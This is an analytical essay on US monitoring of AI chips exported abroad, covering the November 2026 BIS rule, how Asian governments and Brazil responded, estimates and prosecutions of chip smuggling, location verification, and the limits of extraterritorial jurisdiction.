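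Opposition parties of the right and the left protested in parliament the next day and walked out. They argued that American inspectors on Indian military bases would compromise the country's sovereignty. Krishna answered that the arrangement only standardized existing practice. Later that month the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, told the lower house that the United States could not inspect anything unilaterally and would have to request inspections at a date and place acceptable to India.

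Singh defended inspections by saying that India kept control of the procedure, not by denying that they involved sovereignty. Control of the procedure is a reasonable test for the AI rules too. An American officer who wants to count servers in a Malaysian building has to ask permission in much the same way. But BIS doesn't need permission to see customers' ownership records, and since November 2026 it has relied on those far more than on visits.

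The 2009 arrangement covered weapons, a small and separate part of trade. For goods with civilian uses, BIS has for years kept an export control officer at the US embassy in New Delhi whose work includes end-use checks on Indian companies, and this has never caused a walkout.

### India and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, placed India in the middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. India faced this new restriction in the same week that BIS removed the three nuclear bodies from the Entity List, which ended one of the last restrictions imposed after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

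Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry group, expected little effect in the short term but worried about the years after 2027, when companies might have to delay or shrink data centers with several hundred thousand chips. India's plans at the time were consistent with both views. On 30 January the government announced 18,693 AI processors for a national pool open to researchers and start-ups, well under half of the 50,000-chip cap even if all of them had been H100s. But the conglomerate Reliance was reportedly planning a data center of up to three gigawatts in the state of Gujarat. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 50,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a fortieth of that capacity. Reliance would have depended on BIS's separate allowances for approved operators.

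The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it, and India's position has improved since. In a joint statement in February 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a plan to build large AI data centers in India with American technology. They also accepted that the two countries would have to address the controls needed to protect that technology. A year later, a joint statement on trade provided for more Indian purchases of AI processors, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI.

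On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its new rule, the leaders of the United States, India, Australia and Japan held their first summit in two years. Trump was seeking deeper AI cooperation with all three partners, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. India is not among the five countries whose companies now need a license for most advanced chips. Its membership of Pax Silica cannot explain this, because Singapore is also a member and is among the five.

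### The hierarchy or India's place in it

India used to object to the hierarchy itself. Until 2006, it regularly sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution to complain that exclusive export control groups held back developing countries, and to call for rules negotiated by all interested states. The groups then began to admit India. In 2016 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose guidelines the United States had invoked against India's rocket engines, and it joined two similar groups over the next two years. When India reintroduced a resolution under the old title in 2017, it left out the complaint, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

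India may have considered the hierarchy unfair and still sought the best position it could get within it. It also continues to use the language of equality. At the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, India promoted a charter on spreading access to AI more widely, though the charter is voluntary and does not commit anyone to selling chips.

The 2009 debate fits the cynical reading least well. India's standing in Washington had never been better, since the United States had won it an exemption from international nuclear trade rules less than a year before. The opposition protested anyway, because it objected to American inspectors on principle. But opposition parties can act on principle more easily than governments can. Judging by their actions, Indian governments object mainly to India's own place in the system, and they have complained less about the system as that place has improved.

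Objections are few now, but that may change. The November rule on renting applies to data centers everywhere, including those in India, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five. An Indian operator that lost a shipment because of one Chinese customer would probably soon object in the same terms used in the 1990s.

### Singapore

The governments of the five listed countries had to respond at once, and Singapore gave the most careful answer. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters in Manila on 17 November that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. He added that businesses in Singapore should still comply with such controls, and that firms using the country to get around them would face "clear and firm action". He also said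 his government could facilitate American checks if the United States had concerns.

Singapore had already facilitated a US check in June 2025, when BIS officers visited the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed to check its goods, its documents and how the goods were being used, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other firms that February, over possible false declarations made when buying servers.

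Two hypothetical cases illustrate the line Wong drew. In the first, a company in Singapore tells its supplier that a batch of servers will stay in the country, then sends them to Shenzhen. It may have committed fraud or made a false customs declaration. Both are offences under Singapore's law, so the police can act without enforcing another country's rules. In the second, a company openly rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese firm without a US license, which breaks only an American rule. Wong's promise of firm action against circumvention might cover the second company, but he did not say which Singapore law it would have broken.

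A week later, he described closer cooperation. The day after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, he said in Canberra that Singapore was working with the United States to enforce the chip controls while pursuing possible breaches of its own law, as Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Wong also argued that trade statistics exaggerate Singapore's role. According to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2024, but products shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 1%. The figures differ because international companies like to handle purchasing from an office in Singapore and have the products shipped elsewhere, often without passing through the country.

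These figures can support either side. They show that few of the chips are used in Singapore, where the government says it knows exactly how data centers deploy them. But a smuggler would also want chips billed in one country and delivered in another, and Singapore's knowledge of its own data centers does not help locate the other 21 dollars' worth delivered elsewhere.

Wong was neutral in the wider rivalry. In the same interview, he welcomed China's proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

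### Malaysia

Malaysia had begun planning its own monitoring before the American rule came out. On 12 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) notes that the country was then under renewed scrutiny over whether companies were using it to evade US controls.

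Johari responded to the rule by saying that operators should comply with it. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had explained the requirements, and he welcomed the "clear direction" the rule would give investors. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centers had re-exported chips, and that it wanted names and shipping documents before it acted. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." The complaint is about reciprocity, because American officials ask Malaysia for information about its data centers but, by Johari's account, had not shared the information behind their suspicions.

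Malaysia's planned disclosure law will require data centers to declare only those processors that are subject to US export controls, Johari said in a written reply quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. US regulations will therefore determine which operators the Malaysian law covers. An operator with 5,000 Nvidia chips would have to report them, while one with 5,000 Chinese chips that fell outside the US rules would not. A government that wanted to know how much AI computing power its country had, or how much electricity AI would need, would count all of these chips.

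The Malaysian ministry does not yet know which data center operators have Chinese customers. One analyst called this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose this information, most had signed confidentiality agreements, and companies that only rent out space and power often cannot see who uses the machines. Parliament is due to receive a broader data center bill in 2027. Until then, Malaysia has its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, with additional requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country.

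Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States, because data centers accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia's government came closest to a statement of principle. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), the communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the trade in chips served the country's productivity and complied with international law. She described Indonesia as nonaligned and also as a friend of the United States. Her reference to international law suggests a distinction between breaking an American rule and breaking one that binds every country. However, in February 2026 Indonesia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, and the agreement's chapter on economic security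 commits it to cooperate on US export controls over sensitive technology.

Ten days later she announced three steps, which the newspaper Jawa Pos described in *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). The ministries would agree on a common position, data centers would have to learn more about their customers, and the government would talk to the United States about licensing. Indonesia may go further than Washington on the second step. BIS's rule is mainly about ownership, while Meutya wants operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, an idea known as "know your customer's workload". An operator that fully followed her advice would have to look into its customers' work, which customers might object to more than questions about shareholders.

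The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a race over which it had little control. An investment category made up largely of data centers had brought in 195.7 trillion rupiah, about $10.7 billion, from January to September. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, M. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, objected that investors who once had to satisfy only Indonesian regulators must now satisfy American ones as well.

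Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said shortly before the announcement that a change in US policy was unlikely to affect the country (reported in 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*). The central bank also expected a limited impact, though with a proviso, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). The vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, sounded more concerned. She promised to scrutinize data centers that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them, and she warned that new projects might not be finished if they failed to win American approval.

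On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro not to deliver orders to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026)). Meutya said her ministry had received no official notice from the companies. If the report is right, the rule temporarily had the effect of a ban, even though it provides for each application to be judged on its merits and BIS had not ordered a ban. Nvidia apparently thought it safer to pause all these shipments than to risk a violation, as companies tend to when penalties are heavy and guidance is late.

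People close to Brazil's government told reporters that it might negotiate or challenge the US restrictions on chip sales, but that it had not decided what to do and the matter had not caused much concern. They also acknowledged how much control the United States has over the supply of these chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

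In *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026), Juliana Antonelli, who directs the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepts that the security argument is serious and that no country has to hand its strategic technology to adversaries. But she argues that the rule turns an ordinary commercial relationship into a permanent process of political authorization. Brazil can still buy chips, she says, but a foreign power now has a say in what infrastructure Brazil builds. Her objection does not assume that Washington is acting in bad faith, so evidence of chip smuggling does not refute it.

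### Compliance and consent

All five governments were more accommodating than China, but they had good reason to withhold even strong objections because BIS was deciding how to treat their companies when they spoke. Cooperation with the United States counts in a license application. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) explains that the rule also provides for watching countries that tolerate evasion, and that the possible consequences include import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips and a lower classification in the US export control system. American officials could cite the governments' responses as evidence that they accept the monitoring, but these incentives make that evidence weak.

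Johari's advice that operators should follow the American rules is therefore evidence of compliance, but little evidence of agreement. Brazil's silence is also weak evidence of agreement, since its officials may be unaffected so far or may see no point in protesting.

Some governments that cooperate may do so willingly. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 and admitted BIS inspectors that June, well before the new license requirement existed. It promotes itself as a place where contracts and documents can be trusted, so false declarations hurt its business regardless of Washington's views. Its acceptance of on-site checks at Singapore companies therefore seems close to real consent. Malaysia's case is less clear. Johari announced the monitoring law four days before the American rule, but US pressure had already begun, and the law's limitation to US-controlled chips suggests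 that he meant it to satisfy Washington.

One test of whether a government wants a control for its own reasons is whether it would keep the control without the threat of being denied chips. Singapore would presumably still prosecute people who lie to its customs officers, but Malaysia would be much less likely to keep counting only American chips.

When these governments did complain, it was mostly about supply: when the chips would come, how to apply for a license and what would happen to investment. Singapore asked for "trusted access" and Thailand for talks to make sure that chips kept arriving. In effect, they were offering to accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer restrictions on their chip supply. This weakens any claim that developing countries as a group find American checks intolerable, but not Antonelli's point, because a country makes such an offer only when someone else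 controls the supply.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The best-known figures on who controls the supply come from Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford. They used large cloud companies' public lists of data centers to identify where customers could rent AI chips. They found such facilities in only 32 countries, about one in six, the New York Times reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of them. Africa and South America had almost none, and India had at least five.

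*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, divided countries by the kind of chip they had. "Compute North" countries host chips powerful enough to train advanced models. "Compute South" countries have older or weaker chips, which are better suited to running models that others have trained. The remaining countries are "compute deserts".

Hawkins and her colleagues count only places where the public can rent chips, so they miss private and government facilities. They also count a site with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The construction boom of 2026 has surely changed the numbers, most of all in Southeast Asia. But more construction does not necessarily mean more independence. The researchers distinguish between having a data center on a country's territory, having a domestic company run it, and having access to domestically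 designed chips. A Malaysian data center that Microsoft owns and fills with Nvidia chips meets only the first condition.

The exemption for American companies adds to this dependence. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore adviser to AI companies, expects the license requirement to affect anyone who wants to own chips, such as telecommunications firms, research institutes and national AI projects. Those who rent from an American cloud provider will notice much less, he says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. A university in Bandung that wants to own 500 chips would have to wait for a license, which Hendrichs thinks could delay new projects by months. If it rented the same chips from an American company nearby, it could start as soon as they were installed. The rule therefore gives the university a strong reason to rent, even though it may still own chips.

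Renting from American companies may not be safe either. According to the Jakarta Post's editorial, on 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, because he wanted them to build at home. A country's own companies could then be waiting for licenses while American companies no longer want to build there.

Southeast Asia also depends on China, in its case for customers. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips helped drive the region's data center boom, and the Institute for Progress forecast that about 75% of the AI computing power China uses abroad would be there by the end of 2026. Data centers built for those customers now need American permission to keep serving them at scale.

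The obvious alternative to American chips is Chinese ones. Serpro, the Brazilian government's computing company, has tested Huawei's Ascend processors with good results and is negotiating a first delivery. According to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, Serpro says this plan predates the American rule and that it will keep buying from Nvidia. But in May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. In the same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Ascend chips, and her ministry withdrew the announcement within about a day.

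One weakness in the argument about dependence is that export controls are not the main reason more than 150 countries had no public AI computing facilities in the Oxford count. A data center with 10,000 H100s costs several hundred million dollars and needs a reliable 14 megawatts, and most poorer countries are short of both money and power. If BIS abolished every license requirement, Malawi would still have no AI data center. The charge that the United States is holding developing countries back by withholding chips applies to a middle group that can afford the chips but may not get them. That group is small, but it includes most of the poorer countries with a realistic chance of building their own AI industries.

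### The vote at the United Nations

It is hard to tell from press statements how many governments share this objection, but the UN General Assembly has voted on a similar one. In December 2021, China introduced a resolution on peaceful uses of technology. It expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations. The assembly adopted it as resolution 76/234, with 78 votes in favor, 53 against and 32 abstentions.

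Another 30 of the 193 members did not vote, so 40% of all members supported China's text, 27% opposed it and about a third did neither. Supporters were mostly developing countries, and the opponents included the United States and most of its allies. Developing countries make up well over half of the membership, so many of them did not support the text. China obtained a second resolution on the subject in 2022.

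The 2021 vote came ten months before the first American controls on AI chips and almost five years before the rule on renting. The resolution covers technology in general, from vaccines to nuclear medicine, and criticizes the denial of access to it, but does not mention location checks or customer records. Some of the 78 governments may also have voted for it as a favor to China. The figure is therefore a rough measure of how many governments were willing to say in public that export controls treat poorer countries unfairly. It does not measure how many would object to an American inspector, since a government could have voted for the resolution and still let one in.

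## The US case for monitoring

Supporters of the monitoring include BIS, members of Congress from both parties and researchers at several Washington think tanks. Their combined case rests on five claims:

1. Advanced AI chips have military and other dangerous uses, so the United States has reason to keep them from some buyers.
2. A license requirement that nobody checks is easy to evade.
3. Buyers abroad are free to refuse the conditions and buy other chips.
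4. The conditions call for limited information, mainly where the chips are and who uses them.
5. No international body exists that could do the checking instead.

Many supporters add that monitoring is the milder policy, because a government that can check on its chips can safely let more countries have them.

### Military and civilian uses

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records how legislators made the argument on 3 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the United States was in a race to control machine intelligence and must not lose it. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she had not come across any American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Warren was talking about weapons, while Scott also had economic leadership in mind, which is the motive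 Chinese officials complain about.

The legal case for monitoring rests on US export rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, these rules reflect a formal judgment that sending large amounts of computing power to China would pose an unacceptable risk to national security. China's ministries object that the same chips also have civilian uses. Supporters of monitoring say this is why the seller has to know who the user is.

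Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in a 2025 paper that Kellerman discusses in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. They liken AI chips to weapons of mass destruction and want to track the chips so that rogue actors cannot get them. The comparison is exaggerated, since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work.

Washington's own licensing is also hard to reconcile with the security argument. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, some of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to China's military. These approvals make it harder for the administration to say that it monitors a data center in Johor because these chips are too dangerous for China to have. However, the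 approvals do not prove that the chips are harmless, and many legislators want to stop such sales.

### Estimates of smuggling

Early estimates of chip smuggling were small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. American politicians and journalists now quote the 140,000 figure most often.

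The figure of 140,000 smuggled chips is an estimate from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's model of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large volumes from server makers and divert part of them. Grunewald and Fist ran the model many times with random values for the unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and 140,000 was the median result. The model's inputs came largely from news reports.

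CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they do not have, and two dealers can advertise the same chips. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

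A later estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI computing power, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. It combines two calculations:

- The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It subtracts something for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then adds smuggling that nobody noticed. The median is about 530,000.
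- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each is thought to sell. The median is about 700,000.

The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, which means each discovered chip represents four smuggled chips. At 80%, it would represent only 1.25. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second calculation uses much of CNAS's method and some of its numbers, so the agreement between the two organizations is weaker evidence than it appears.

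Two cases make up about 90% of the diverted computing power that Epoch AI lists. One involves servers from the American company Super Micro Computer, and the other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro (co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun) with conspiring to send servers to China in violation of export controls. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Prosecutors gave a dollar figure only for the servers diverted between late April and mid-May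 2025, which they said were worth at least $510 million.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiracy and obstruction of justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. His plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the full $2.5 billion figure or the guilt of Liaw, whose case is pending, or Chang, who is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

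The indictment also alleges that in December 2025, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department end-use check, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. The real servers were already in China. Dummy servers can fool an officer who counts boxes, but they could not have signed a random number with a secret key, so the case is a strong argument for location verification.

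Other cases are smaller. Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports that investigators in Texas broke up a network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner in a separate case, though the accusation has not been proven.

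Nvidia's position has changed too. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he did "believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang has long opposed tighter controls, which makes his admission somewhat more credible.

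### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is under suspicion because it imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at its sites. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips from 2023 onward, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 may be in China. They may also have been in storage. Huang told the Senate that data centers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. He added that Nvidia eventually "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

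Huang says Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore's own investigation also covers whether servers sent to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. The blacklisting is an administrative decision by BIS, not a verdict. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

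The political scandal around the case does not help to establish where the 50,000 chips are. It began in November, when Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that the executive is a spy, and the US attorney general said that month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

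Location verification might have settled the matter sooner, but only for chips that were switched on, because a chip still in its box cannot respond to a signal. Regular reporting would at least have shown which chips had never come online, and an inspector could then have asked to see them.

### What the evidence says about denial

The estimates and prosecutions support the claim that licenses are evaded when checks are weak. The scale is uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far too large to come from a few students carrying chips in their luggage. BIS is also a small agency. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from three reported deals.

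This evidence does not show that the United States is right to deny China the chips. Smuggling exists because of the export restrictions, and it seems to grow when they become stricter. After Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation. The estimates also don't cover how buyers used the chips, so they count a weapons laboratory's purchases the same way as a video-game company's.

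Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale to China of 880,000 chips roughly as powerful as H100s. That is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Chinese regulators blocked H200 imports, so many of the chips may never have arrived. Still, the smuggling estimates mainly measure how much US rules were broken, rather than how much harm resulted.

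Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data center capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Scott grouped remote access with smuggling as a way to evade or violate the controls, but renting was generally considered legal before November 2026, although BIS now disputes this for some cases. The Johor figure is therefore evidence of a gap in the old rules rather than of widespread lawbreaking.

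### Consent and limited data

Supporters can say that nobody has to buy an American chip, and that a seller may attach conditions to a sale. The November rule strengthens this argument for new purchases. If a chip is exported without a license, the exporter must now tell the buyer that later renting it out above the threshold would need permission from BIS, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A buyer who then takes the chip has accepted the condition. An operator who bought chips in 2024 never had that choice, yet the rule applies to those chips too. Even new buyers have less choice than the argument suggests, because the alternatives to Nvidia's chips are much weaker.

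The claim that monitoring would collect only limited data is most convincing for location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a timing check does not expose the data a chip is processing. In one demonstration, a start-up located an H100 to within about 500 km. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is less than the price of many single orders of AI servers.

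Some supporters describe only the least intrusive part of the monitoring, a timing check that gives a chip's rough location. Customer records reveal much more. A list of a data center's customers and their owners is commercially valuable and shows who is building AI and on what scale.

### Easier access in return for checks

Senator Cotton presented the Chip Security Act as a way to expand foreign access to American technology without endangering national security. The reasoning is sound, though the record is mixed. If BIS cannot tell whether chips sent to a country will stay there, its safest course is to refuse to license the exports.

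The Gulf states fit the claim best. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both countries had needed licenses since 2023. But both had also promised very large investments in the United States, so it is hard to say how much the checks contributed to their access. The January 2026 policy on China similarly reopened H200 sales in return for checks, but the US government also took a 25% cut.

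Singapore is the worst fit for the argument that countries can accept monitoring in return for easier imports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it on the list of five countries in November 2026 despite its cooperation over Megaspeed. BIS also listed Malaysia, despite that country's plan for a monitoring law. In the same month, BIS abolished its approval scheme for foreign data centers, which had offered easier imports in return for regular inspections.

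BIS may still reward cooperation when it decides on license applications from the five countries. So far, the clearest case of using monitoring instead of denial is the exemption for American companies. A Malaysian company cannot get the same terms by offering to report more.

Many legislators want both more monitoring and tighter limits on chip sales, and are not offering to trade one for the other. Besides the Chip Security Act, Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would let it block chip sales to China and other adversaries much as it can block arms sales. Both bills have bipartisan support.

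### American critics of location tracking

Joseph Hoefer doubts that tracking would work. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), he argues that a chip's location means little by itself, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a Chinese one. He also expects hackers to attack any tracking system, smugglers to fool it with proxy servers, and honest companies to bear most of the cost.

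Hoefer's point about location is right, and it is why BIS also wants ownership records. The objection about proxies is weaker, because a proxy only adds delay and so cannot make a distant chip look close. Hoefer still supports some monitoring. He recommends better vetting of customers and closer monitoring of cloud companies, which is roughly what BIS ordered eighteen months later.

Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress in July 2025 to study whether tracking was feasible before requiring it. Critics also fear that tracking would drive buyers to Huawei. Kellerman thinks other countries will not tolerate an arrangement in which Washington can track the world's best chips and switch them off. The Chip Security Act does not require an off switch, so that part of his objection applies to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang but not to the bill.

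*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes certifying distributors and requiring that chips be shipped by approved companies that report to BIS. This would shift some of the burden from foreign data centers to the companies that sell and move the chips, but it would not address the renting of chips.

### Washington and global AI governance

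No international body could take over the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no mandate over computer chips, and no treaty requires states to declare their data centers. But the US government does not want such a body. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had told the United Nations much the same in September 2025. He argued that bureaucracy and centralized control would hold AI back, and that countries could gain real sovereignty by owning and using the best technology, meaning American technology. The United States still endorsed the summit's voluntary closing declaration.

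The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a similar rationale for the November rule, saying it wanted to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while preventing uses that threaten US security. Its announcement does not mention common rules or any checks on computing power in the United States.

Officials therefore do not offer the monitoring as a step toward shared rules, and they cannot fairly treat the lack of an international inspector as something outside their control. Researchers outside the government can cite that lack more consistently, because they can support American checks now and an international system later. Kratsios's position also leaves open mutual inspections between countries, such as those the United States and the Soviet Union made of each other's missile sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles,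 without a global authority supervising them.

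## Does US monitoring exceed lawful jurisdiction?

No international body inspects exported chips, so the checks on them rest on American law alone. Chinese officials say this law has no authority over a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese one, and they are partly right. The US rules include both promises that buyers make to get chips and orders to foreign companies that have owned their chips for years, and international law treats the two very differently.

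### How far a state's law may reach

International lawyers distinguish between making a rule and enforcing it. The classic judgment on both is the *Lotus* case of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted a French officer after his steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. France objected that Turkey could not try him for something he had done on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote after the judges split evenly. The court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad.

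Most lawyers now think that freedom is narrower, and that a state needs a real connection with the conduct it regulates. Four kinds of connection matter for AI chips:

- **Territory:** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including which goods leave.
- **Nationality:** It may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. A company normally has the nationality of the country under whose law its founders set it up, whoever owns the shares.
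- **Effects:** It may regulate conduct abroad that has direct and substantial effects at home. American courts have applied this to foreign cartels since 1945, and the European Union's courts now accept a version of it.
- **Protection:** It may regulate what foreigners do abroad if this threatens its security. The usual examples are spying and forging its currency.

None of these lets a state send its officials to enforce a rule abroad. An American officer who searched a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent would break international law, even if he had a good reason for the search.

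### The pipeline dispute of 1982

More than forty years ago, America's closest allies made the same objection that China has made. West European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying such equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment using licensed American technology. Many of the European companies had already signed contracts.

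The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, made a formal legal protest in August. It argued that a subsidiary founded in Europe was not American, and that goods and technology have no nationality that would let a state regulate whoever holds them abroad. Some licensees had promised in their contracts to obey US export rules, but the Community said Washington could not use private contracts to impose its foreign policy in Europe. It also saw no effects in the United States direct enough to justify the ban.

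France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and Britain forbade four companies to comply with the US ban. In response, the United States cut several European companies off from American supplies.

In September 1982, a court in The Hague ruled on a smaller order. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union, but then refused to deliver them because of the American ban. The court ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty. The judge reasoned that Sensor was Dutch because it had been founded under Dutch law, and that a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States supported this. The judge found that the protective principle of jurisdiction did not cover the foreign policy interest behind the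 ban. The judge also could not see how a non-American company's sale of goods from outside the United States would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

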